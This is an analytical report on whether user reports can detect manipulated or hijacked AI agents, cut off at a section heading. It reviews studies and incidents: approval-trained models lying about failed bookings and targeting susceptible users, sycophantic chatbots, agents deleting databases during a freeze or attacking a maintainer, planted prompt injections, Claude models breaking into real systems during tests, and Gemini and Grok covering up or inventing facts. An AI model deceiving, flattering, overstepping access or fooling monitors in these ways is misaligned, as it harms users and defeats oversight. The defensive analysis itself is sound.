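Many companies already collect a simple form of user report, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of a chatbot's answer. The available evidence suggests that searching the worst-rated conversations would often miss manipulation, because users don't always dislike being manipulated.

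*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' claims that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

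The most common type of severe case, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Not all of this is manipulation, since a user may simply ask for a ready-made message and get one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, the finding shows that a high rating isn't evidence that an agent treated its user well.

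Sharma and colleagues found that some people sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given at the end of the conversation would have missed that regret. A reporting system for manipulation should therefore let people report old conversations, and could ask them again after they have had time to see the results.

#### Training an agent on approval

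Developers can also train a model on users' ratings of it, which may teach it the behaviour that user reports should catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A small language model talked to the simulated users, and other models generated their approval or disapproval. The researchers then retrained the small model to produce more of what had earned approval, and repeated the process several times.

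The model learned to encourage simulated therapy patients' harmful habits when that pleased the patients. As a booking assistant, it learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the tool had returned an error. The users couldn't see the error, so they gave the lie a good rating. A real customer would find out later, after their rating had already reinforced the lie.

Williams and colleagues also made only 2% of the simulated patients susceptible to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Targeting like this would badly weaken user reporting. If an agent manipulated all of its 1,000 users and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, at least one would almost certainly report it. If it manipulated only 2% of them, or 20 users, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. Susceptible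 users are probably less likely than others to complain, and if each had only a 1% chance of reporting the agent, that figure would fall to 18%. An investigator who followed up a report by testing the agent might see nothing unusual.

The simulation made targeting easier because the researchers had another model write background details implying that a susceptible patient was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users rarely come with such a description. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not that any released model has learned it. Part of the concern has since become more concrete. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of its chatbot in 2025, and in the ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed, real users approved of conversations that may not serve them well.

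### Whether labels and training could help

People may miss manipulation because nobody has taught them to recognise it, and results from the AI Watchdog briefings offer some support for this. People who read a briefing flagged about 10% of manipulative messages, while people who had no help flagged 3.7%. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. A larger trial would be worthwhile, but even if it confirmed the improvement, users would still miss about nine in ten manipulative messages. Writing an example of manipulation as well as reading the briefing added almost no further improvement.

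Labels help only if they tell people something they don't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. The notice made almost no difference to how much the chatbot changed their opinions, since 98% of the people who didn't see it realized they were talking to an AI anyway. Reading the chatbot's instructions roughly halved the change in opinion, from about 13 points to 6.3.

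The "Sponsored" label in the shopping experiment fell between these two. Participants who saw it, along with a warning at the start, chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, not significantly less than the 61.2% without a label. Their average score for identifying the promoted products, counting anyone who sensed no bias as zero, rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still low for people who could see the labels. Some may have noticed the promotions but decided the agent wasn't biased because it labeled them openly.

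Detailed warnings had the largest effect. People who used the DISARM interface moved only 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than those without it. But the interface took its warnings from the agent's plan, where the agent recorded the tactic it was about to use. An outsider wouldn't have access to that plan, and a company that wanted to manipulate its customers would have no reason to publish it. When the designers used software to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators.

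The AI Watchdog software worked from the text and matched the script about 80% of the time. But its task was easier because the researchers had told the chatbot to use five clearly defined tactics and had given the software the same definitions. An agent that chose its own methods would be harder to detect.

Such warnings may still be worth showing, because people can resist manipulation without identifying it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the dismissible warning led to no apparent increase in flags, but far fewer of the people who saw it chose the worse hotel.

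## Who found real cases of misbehaving agents

In the experiments in the last two sections, researchers planted a fault and counted the people who noticed it. Real incidents are recorded only after somebody finds them, so they can't show how often users miss one, but they can show who discovered the problem, how long it took and what signs were visible.

### Damage in plain view

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the deletion happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Lemkin discovered the fault through the damage it caused. Nothing suggests that an outsider had tampered with the agent, so this was a malfunction rather than a compromise.

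Lemkin posted about it on X on 18 July, with screenshots in which the agent admitted to ignoring instructions (SFist, 2025). Replit's chief executive replied on 20 July in a message that began "We saw Jason's post" (quoted by NDTV). The company promised a refund and began separating test databases from live ones.

Lemkin was right that data had been lost, but at first he believed the agent when it said the data couldn't be restored. He later recovered it by hand. A report sent before then would have repeated the agent's mistake as fact.

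Other users have found damage in much the same way. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user was ordering it to stop. Another agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped a drive that held years of photographs.

Sometimes an agent harms someone who isn't using it. In one case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote a public account of the incident, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not told it to do anything like this. A report button in the owner's software would not have helped Shambaugh.

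### Flattery that passed the tests

The best-known case of users objecting to a manipulative system involves a chatbot rather than an agent with many tools. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update was released despite these problems.

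OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good. The company had also tried it on a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly" off, but none had explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI decided to release it based on the favourable figures. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

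Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed the flattery. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) says several journalists were looking to write about it by 30 April. OpenAI says it was monitoring user feedback and other signals that weekend, but it doesn't separate their effects. So users were the first to object loudly, though a few employees had been uneasy earlier.

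One group of users liked the model and another complained about it, probably partly because of the number of people involved. A small minority who object have little effect on an average rating, but all the complaints come from them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 had complained (an invented rate), OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. At the same rate, a trial with 10,000 users would have had about a 10% chance of producing at least one.

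A more basic weakness of the ratings was that OpenAI had also used them to train the model, which it believes probably made the flattery worse. Training on approval from simulated users had a similar effect in the study by Williams and colleagues.

This case is more encouraging than the experiments, in which few people flagged manipulation, but the problem was also easy to notice. The change was abrupt and affected everyone, and regular users knew how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. If a model had steered people subtly since its first release, users would have had no earlier behavior to compare it with.

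### Tampering that specialists found

Outsiders had tampered with the software in the next two cases, and the known discoveries came from people or programs that examine code.

Amazon's Q extension, which adds an AI assistant to a popular code editor, had nearly a million installations. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that on 13 July 2025 an intruder added a prompt to the extension's public code, telling the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released it on 17 July. Security researchers contacted the company on 23 July, and it published a clean version the next day.

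According to the statement that Toulas quotes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, outside researchers reported a way to make unapproved changes to the code, and AWS then found the malicious change by forensic analysis. AWS's updated bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), mentions only the company's own investigation. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one makes it fairly clear that the outside researchers raised the alarm.

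Users could hardly have reported the attack, because AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from working. Toulas notes that some people dispute this and say the code ran but did no harm. Either way, nobody lost any files. The six days between release and discovery may also be a poor guide to other attacks. The intruder told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's weak security (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*), and an intruder who wanted to steal something would have tried harder to stay hidden.

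The second case did involve theft. An independent developer had published postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark. Fifteen versions worked properly. The next one, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a line of code that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to a server the developer controlled. Postmark has confirmed the copying and says it had nothing to do with the package.

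Koi Security, a company that sells protection against such packages, found the extra line after its automatic scanner flagged a change in behaviour. It published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the company took at most eight days to find the line.

The emails still reached their intended recipients, so users had no failure to report. Koi Security guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package. If each had even a 1% chance of noticing the copies, the chance that at least one would notice was about 95%. Koi's account mentions nobody who did. The guess is rough, and an organisation may have noticed and kept quiet, but it would be unsurprising if nobody noticed, since the only trace was in an email log.

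The discovery also didn't protect people who had already installed the package. The developer deleted it from the public registry, but installed copies kept forwarding users' email, and someone still had to tell those users to remove the package.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies during security tests. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

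Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By 24 July Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest dating from April. In the most serious one, a model extracted passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

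Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. They could inspect their systems and had good reason to protect them, but nobody had told them where to look.

As part of one incident, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The removal limited the spread but didn't lead anyone to trace the package to the model.

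Anthropic's first search also missed some runs. The company found them in August while gathering records for an outside review, and they included a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, using software to pick out 9.2 million for a closer look, and found no further cases as serious.

Anthropic also tested whether newer monitoring software would have caught the earlier incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI case because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A specialist tool can evidently make the same mistake as a trusting user. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

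User reports could not have helped here, because each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part. A human tester doesn't guarantee early detection either. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Scientific American reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test as it ran.

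### Comparing the cases

The table gives the time from the start of the fault, or from its release to users, until somebody recognised it.

| Case | What there was to see | Who noticed first | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery in the answers | Users, after vague unease among OpenAI's testers | About 3 days |
| Replit agent, July 2025 | A missing database | The user | Unknown, but the company replied 2 days after the user's post |
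| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A change in public code, with no damage | Outside researchers | 6 days |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | One line of code and an extra address in email logs | A security company's scanner | At most 8 days |
| matplotlib agent, early 2026 | A public blog post | The person it attacked | Unknown |
| Three Claude break-ins, from April 2026 | Test records and traces on the victims' systems | The developer, though PyPI had removed one package | Up to about 3 months |
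| Claude break-in, January 2026 | The same | The developer, at the second attempt | About 7 months |

These cases broadly suggest that users find visible damage while specialists find hidden tampering. Users found the missing database and the flattery. As far as the published accounts show, no user complaint exposed either of the two tampered products. Similarly, most people in HAT-Lab missed attacks that left their work looking normal.

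However, the division has more to do with access than with expertise. Shambaugh could read a blog post about himself, though he was neither a user nor an investigator. Anthropic found the break-ins because it held the records. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also describe a user who caught Google's Gemini hiding that it had used stored personal information. The product displayed some of the model's reasoning, which included a plan for a cover story. Without that display, the user would have seen only a plausible excuse.

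The table's seven cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and the pattern among them partly reflects how they became public. Security companies publish what their scanners find because it advertises the scanners. People who lose a database tell their followers. If an employee notices a tampered tool and tells only the IT department, the case doesn't appear in the table.

### Collecting users' posts

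Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected reports that users had posted on X to try to get beyond a handful of famous cases. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers don't share. They also counted behaviour that met only part of the definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

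Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. They required the image or link because they wanted transcripts, which are better evidence than a complaint alone.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
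| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

Only about one in 200 of the posts that passed the first screening also passed the second. That rate doesn't measure the precision of user reports, because many of the discarded posts were jokes, advertising or general talk about AI rather than reports. A report button would avoid most of that material, though it would also bring in mistaken reports.

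Of the 698 surviving incidents, 516 (74%) got the lowest passing score, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The matplotlib case was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The model's scores agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked the 52 to include examples of each behaviour they had identified, so good cases were far more common among them than in the full stream. If the model wrongly passed one in 1,000 of the 183,420 posts, those errors would make up about 180 of the 895, or a fifth.

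The scoring was deliberately cautious. The model had to choose the lower score when in doubt and treat anything that could be an ordinary error as one. This should have removed many false cases, along with some real ones whose posts didn't include enough evidence.

The scoring also marked down cases where a person had provoked the behaviour, for example by tricking the model into breaking its rules. The results still included a few attacks by outsiders, such as one in which someone persuaded an agent to hand over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. But the search was designed to find agents that misbehave on their own, so it provides little evidence about how often users notice a hijacked one.

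Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts passing the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that wider use of agents, more capable models or a change in what people post could explain the rise.

The think tank has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents recorded in 2026, most of them posted by software developers. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. That puts June's count well below the 319 recorded in the month to mid-March, so if the method hasn't changed, the rise has not been steady.

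### The cases nobody posted

An incident entered this collection only if a user noticed it, thought it important and was willing to publish it with a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that each step loses cases. Less technical users may not recognise what they have seen, and professionals may be unable to share work material. The collection also leaves out people who don't use X.

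Some kinds of cases go unreported more often than others, which distorts the mix of cases as well as the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents cause 1,000 obvious deletions and 1,000 hidden data leaks in a year. Users notice 80% of the deletions and 1% of the leaks, and one in 20 of those who notice posts about it. The public record will contain about 40 deletions and perhaps one leak, and a reader could conclude that agents rarely leak data.

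The collected incidents also can't include deceptions that are still undetected. In one incident, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different, more capable model. In another, the chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. Both deceptions came to light when the agent admitted them, in Grok's case after the user confronted it.

Detection times have the same problem, because they include only attacks that somebody caught. The detection time for postmark-mcp was eight days, but if another tool has been copying emails since the same week and nobody has noticed, the average leaves it out.

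Collections from other sources have different gaps. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, included only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in developers' public documents, and companies supplied the other two. None came from a search of users' posts, but METR believes most of the 24 happened during real use, so an employee may have been the first to notice some of them.

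In five of the 44 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But none effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Like the others, this conclusion covers only known cases, and METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

An organisation can measure part of this gap for its own agents by searching a random sample of old sessions for faults, as Anthropic searched its test records, and checking how many of those faults users reported at the time. This would estimate recall for real incidents, which public posts and news stories cannot do. The estimate would probably be too high, because users and the search would both miss some of the same faults.

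## Deciding from reports whether an agent is at fault

OpenAI had full access to GPT-4o and its training records but still wasn't certain which of its changes had made the model flatter people. A security team that receives the message "the assistant is acting strangely" has far less information. An outsider may have hijacked the agent, the agent may be manipulating its user, or it may have made an ordinary mistake or done nothing wrong.

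### What a usable report contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need after an agent causes harm. Four of these items matter most for a user report.

| Item | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The conversation | What the user asked for and what the agent claimed to have done |
| The tool calls and their results | What the agent actually did |
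| The web pages, emails and files the agent read | Whether somebody planted an instruction or a false statement |
| The exact versions of the model and tools | Whether an update changed the agent, and which other users have the same version |

In HAT-Lab's taxi task, for example, a tool's description contained the attacker's instruction to inflate one firm's price. The conversation would show only a wrong fare. Comparing the tool's reply with the agent's answer would show where the price changed, and the tool's description would show why.

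Without such records, even a known attack can be hard to explain. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, and these two faults would need different repairs.

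Few users could assemble this material, so the report button should attach it, or at least a reference that leads to it. OpenAI's feedback form, for example, lets a user include a conversation ID that the company matches to its logs. The user only has to add what the software can't record, such as what they had wanted, what looked wrong and whether they had already acted on the result. Some evidence exists only on the user's computer, including which accounts they had let the agent access and what software they had installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to provide it voluntarily.

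The agent's own record can still mislead an investigator. When the postmark-mcp package copied people's emails to its developer, code inside the tool added the extra address, so a log of the agent's requests could have looked normal. The package's version number would have been a better clue. A model's written reasoning can also mislead, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

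### A route the agent does not control

HAT-Lab's mail agent deleted the evidence of its leak, and it could have deleted an emailed complaint too. Asking an agent to pass on a complaint is no safer, because it may invent ticket numbers, as Grok did.

The report button should be part of the surrounding application, and both the report and its confirmation should travel directly between the user and the security team through an account the agent can't access. The logs need similar protection, because a report that relies on a record the agent can edit is only as reliable as the agent. HAT-Lab's platform, for example, recorded the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls separately from the agent, so the researchers could reconstruct attacks that participants had missed.

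The button should also save a copy immediately, because a user may report something and leave the agent running overnight, and the agent could then overwrite the files it had been working on.

### Why a fault may not recur

An investigator who gives the agent the same task again may get a different result, because language models generate text partly at random. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the model version, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence). If any of these is missing, a second run without the reported problem is only weak evidence that the agent was not at fault.

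Suppose a planted instruction hijacks an agent on 4% of attempts. Ten replays would show no hijacking about 66% of the time (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). An investigator would need 74 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A rate that low is realistic for the injections now on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to summarise real web pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code and 0.2% with the server's full response. These are averages over many injections, so some may work far more often than others. But the differences between formats show that an investigator who loads the right page in the wrong format may see no fault.

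The page may also have changed. When Khodayari and colleagues checked in January 2026, about 34% of the injections they had found in HTML elements were gone. A site can also show an instruction only to certain agents and serve everyone else a harmless page. The report should therefore include the text the agent received, not just the page's address.

Looking at the page in a browser would rarely help either. About 87% of the injections were invisible to people, often because they were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Searching the saved text for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" works better, but when Google scanned the same kind of web archive, most matches from a simple search were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. Even a genuine injection doesn't show that the agent was manipulated, because the agent may have ignored it. A warning from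 the agent doesn't show that it ignored the injection, because in six trials a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

### What attached logs cost in privacy

A log complete enough to show how a mail agent was hijacked contains the user's mail, including messages from people who never agreed to share them. Employees who know that a report will let the security team read their conversations may not send one, especially if they have asked the agent about their health or their manager.

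Ezell and colleagues propose including only a redacted log in the report and keeping the complete log for investigators to request. This is a sensible default, but redaction can remove the evidence. For example, if the planted instruction is in a private email, software that removes private emails will remove the instruction too. Someone will sometimes have to read the complete log, and the user should be able to find out who read it.

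How long a company keeps its logs also limits what it can investigate. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. A 30-day limit works for faults that users notice at once, but not for poisoned memory, whose symptoms may appear months later. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer where agents handle money or use people's accounts, but those logs would also do the most harm if they leaked.

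### One deployment worked through

Once the organisation can investigate the reports, it has to decide which ones are worth investigating. That decision depends heavily on a few numbers, all of which are assumed in the following example.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users who notice | 8.6% | Borrowed from HAT-Lab |
| Users who report what they notice | 1 in 5 | Invented |
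| Sessions compromised in ordinary times | 1 in 10,000 | Invented |
| Clean sessions that users report anyway | 1 in 1,000 | Invented |
| Sessions per day, each with a different user | 10,000 | Invented |

Each affected user then reports with probability 0.086 × 0.2 = 0.0172. An attack therefore has to affect about 40 users for an even chance of at least one report, and about 173 for a 95% chance. The 8.6% comes from people who were asked directly whether anything had seemed odd, so both user counts are probably too low.

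The formula for precision gives a worse result, since only about 0.17% of reports, or one in 580, would be genuine. The organisation would receive ten false reports a day and roughly one genuine report every two months, which would look much like the others. At half an hour per report, staff would need about 290 hours of review for each genuine one.

#### How common injections are on the web

The base rate of one compromised session in 10,000 is the hardest of these assumptions to check. The best public measurement is of web pages rather than sessions. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages and confirmed injections on 9,676, or about one in 124,000.

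If an agent reads 20 random pages per session (an invented figure), it will encounter an injection in about one session in 6,200. If it follows 4% of those injections, one will hijack it in about one session in 155,000. At that rate, only about one report in 9,000 would be genuine.

Most of those hijackings would do little damage. More than half of the injections were written to disrupt AI systems, typically by telling them to return random numbers or nonsense. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions.

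However, one page in 124,000 is a minimum, because the search relied on known English phrases and so missed disguised instructions and ones hidden in images. It also covered few pages that require a login, and no private email. Agents don't read pages at random either, and injections were rarer on the most popular sites and more common on some kinds of site, including job listings and shops. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting job candidates, much like the hidden note in the CV that fooled HAT-Lab's hiring agent. An agent that screens applications could therefore face a much higher base rate than one that looks up train times.

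The rate is also changing. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although most were still crude. An organisation would get a better estimate of the rate by sampling its own sessions than by using either figure.

### What pooling adds

Reports can be informative together even when each one alone is nearly worthless. In this example, a clean agent draws about 10 reports a day. If a tampered tool compromises 5% of the day's sessions, the 500 affected users send about 8.6 reports and the other 9,500 send about 9.5, for a total of about 18. Nearly half of the reports are then genuine, so checking them becomes worthwhile.

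The organisation could set an alarm to sound when the day's count reaches a certain number. Counts vary by chance, and if reports arrive independently they follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k reports when the average is λ:

probability of k reports = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

An alarm that sounds at 20 or more reports would go off on about 0.35% of clean days, a little more than once a year. It would catch the tampered tool on about 36% of bad days. The table changes one assumption at a time. When the number of false reports changes, the alarm level changes too, so that false alarms stay about as rare.

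| What changes | Average reports, clean day | Average reports, bad day | Alarm level | Clean days with an alarm | Bad days caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 18.1 | 20 | 0.35% | 36% |
| The alarm level is lower | 10 | 18.1 | 15 | 8.3% | 80% |
| 1% of sessions are compromised | 10 | 11.6 | 20 | 0.35% | 2% |
| 10% of sessions are compromised | 10 | 26.2 | 20 | 0.35% | 91% |
| 20% of affected users notice | 10 | 29.5 | 20 | 0.35% | 97% |
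| Users report 1 clean session in 200 | 50 | 56.1 | 71 | 0.30% | 3% |
| Users report 1 clean session in 10,000 | 1 | 9.6 | 5 | 0.37% | 96% |

The number of false reports greatly affects how many bad days the alarm catches. Even if affected users are no more or less observant, the alarm catches nearly every bad day with a tenth as many false reports and almost none with five times as many. The 20% in the fifth row is the rate at which HAT-Lab participants noticed attacks when they saw a constant reminder. Reminders would probably produce more false reports as well. If reminders doubled the number of false reports, an alarm set at 34 would still catch about 81% of bad days.

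Waiting for more reports also makes an attack easier to detect. A clean agent draws about 70 reports a week, and one with 5% of its sessions compromised draws about 127. An alarm set at 95 reports a week would almost always catch the attack, and would go off in only 0.3% of weeks when the agent is clean. But by the end of the week the attacker would have compromised 3,500 sessions.

#### Sorting reports by what they share

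The version numbers in each report allow a better test. Suppose each of 20 tools handles 500 of the 10,000 sessions, and an attacker tampers with one tool. Users of a clean tool send an average of half a report a day, while users of the tampered one send 8.6. If the organisation counts reports separately for each tool and sets the alarm at five a day, it will have a false alarm for at least one tool on about 0.34% of clean days, the same as before. But it will catch the tampered tool on 93% of bad days instead of 36%.

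The same sorting would work for a model version, a shared document or a website that several agents had visited. It would be harder for a cause that nobody had recorded. An organisation that tried hundreds of groupings would also need a higher alarm level for each.

Organisations could also compare reports with one another, since attackers reuse wording. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint took shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, though neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. If an attack reached only two users in each of 100 companies, any one company would find it very hard to spot, but there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 200 users reported it.

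### Where the model breaks

Pooling reports does not help detect an attack aimed at one person. That person reports it with probability 0.0172, and a single extra report would not stand out among the usual ten. The security team can catch such an attack only by judging the report on its own evidence, so it should properly review a report of an unexplained payment even if nobody else has complained.

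Extra users also don't help with a fault that none of them can see, such as the copied emails. Users may all miss even a visible fault if they overlook the same things. Suppose the 8.6% is an average of two equally common kinds of attack, one that nobody notices and one that 17.2% of users notice. An attack on 173 users would then lead to a report only about half the time, instead of 95%. Giving everyone the same training could make this worse if it teaches them all to look in the wrong place.

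The alarm calculation also assumes that false reports from clean sessions are independent of one another. News of a hacked agent could make thousands of people suspicious on the same morning. If the news doubled the rate of false reports for a day, an alarm set at 20 would sound on 53% of such days even though nothing was wrong. An unannounced change to the agent could also prompt many false reports at once, as the genuine password notice did at the bank.

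Sorting reports by tool may help here too, because news coverage should increase reports about every tool and perhaps every agent, while tampering with one tool should increase reports only from its users. Alarm levels taken straight from the Poisson formula will probably be too low, so an organisation could instead set them from several months of real counts, which would include some of these bursts. Sorting may not help with deliberate false reports, because an attacker can choose which tool they seem to implicate.

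### Weighting reporters by their record

One way to reduce the effect of false reports is to give more weight to people who are usually right. *Don't Forget the Human* (Burda, Allodi and Zannone, 2020) proposed this for phishing but didn't test it. The paper suggested identifying "phishing champions", employees who are unusually good at spotting attacks, and responding automatically once enough of them had reported the same email. The main difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is choosing how many reports to require, because requiring few risks a false alarm and waiting for more lets the attack spread.

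Most people's records are probably too short to use, judging from the phishing data. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, 90% of the employees who reported anything sent six reports or fewer in 15 months. More than 60% of reporters were right at least 80% of the time, and 22% were always wrong. These figures may overstate differences in ability, because most of those who were always wrong had reported only one email. If everyone had the same 68% accuracy, 32% of people who reported once would still be wrong. The most active tenth of reporters, who had longer records, were only about 5% more accurate than everyone else.

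People's records of reports about agents would be even less informative. If an employee's reports were five times as likely to be genuine as the average in the worked deployment, fewer than 1% would be genuine. The employee would send about 116 reports on average before the first genuine one, which would take 24 years at six reports every 15 months. Staged faults could give people a record much sooner, but it would only show how well they detect the faults that the organisation thought to stage.

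In *Detecting semantic social engineering attacks with the weakest link*, Heartfield and Loukas (2018) predicted a person's reliability from their profile, so they didn't need a record. They installed a reporting program on 26 volunteers' own computers for 45 days and sent them 11 kinds of simulated deception, including fake Facebook messages and mailed USB sticks. For each report, a machine-learning model estimated how likely the person was to detect an attack, based on their computer skills, their recent security training and how often they used the program or website in question.

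The score correctly predicted whether someone would report an attack or fall for it 74% of the time. Always predicting that they would fall for it would have been right 62% of the time. Heartfield and Loukas got the 74% by choosing the cut-off that worked best on these results, and their default cut-off gave 69%. The score did worst on a fake job offer tailored to the recipient, the kind of attack where a single report matters most.

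Its scores were also never high or low enough to replace a person's judgment. Heartfield and Loukas had planned to automatically accept reports scoring above 85% and reject those scoring below 10%, but no report did either. A security engineer checked them all by hand and classified 87% correctly.

Pooling reports worked better in the same experiment. Between them, the 26 volunteers reported ten of the 11 deceptions, although nine volunteers detected none. The volunteers had agreed to report attacks and were watching for them, so ordinary staff would probably do worse.

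Weighting might still improve the alarm a little. Suppose it removed half of the false reports in the worked deployment and lost only a tenth of the genuine ones. An alarm set at 13 reports would then catch 48% of bad days instead of 36%, with slightly fewer false alarms. Sorting the reports by tool improved the alarm much more, and it doesn't require anyone to rate their colleagues.

Using a reporter's score to decide which reports to read first is safer than using it to close reports. People with little training or experience would tend to get low scores, and an attacker who knew this could target them, expecting the security team to read their reports last.

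## How automatic lockdown can be abused, and how to limit the harm

If a mail agent is sending out private data, a reviewer who opens the report half an hour later may be too late to help. This delay is the argument for locking an agent down, by suspending it or cutting its permissions, as soon as users report it.

The argument for automatic lockdown is strongest when the user can see the damage happening. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an agent kept deleting or archiving hundreds of emails while its user ordered it to stop. A button that cut the agent's access immediately, without anyone checking the report first, would have saved some of the emails.

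### How much time automation saves

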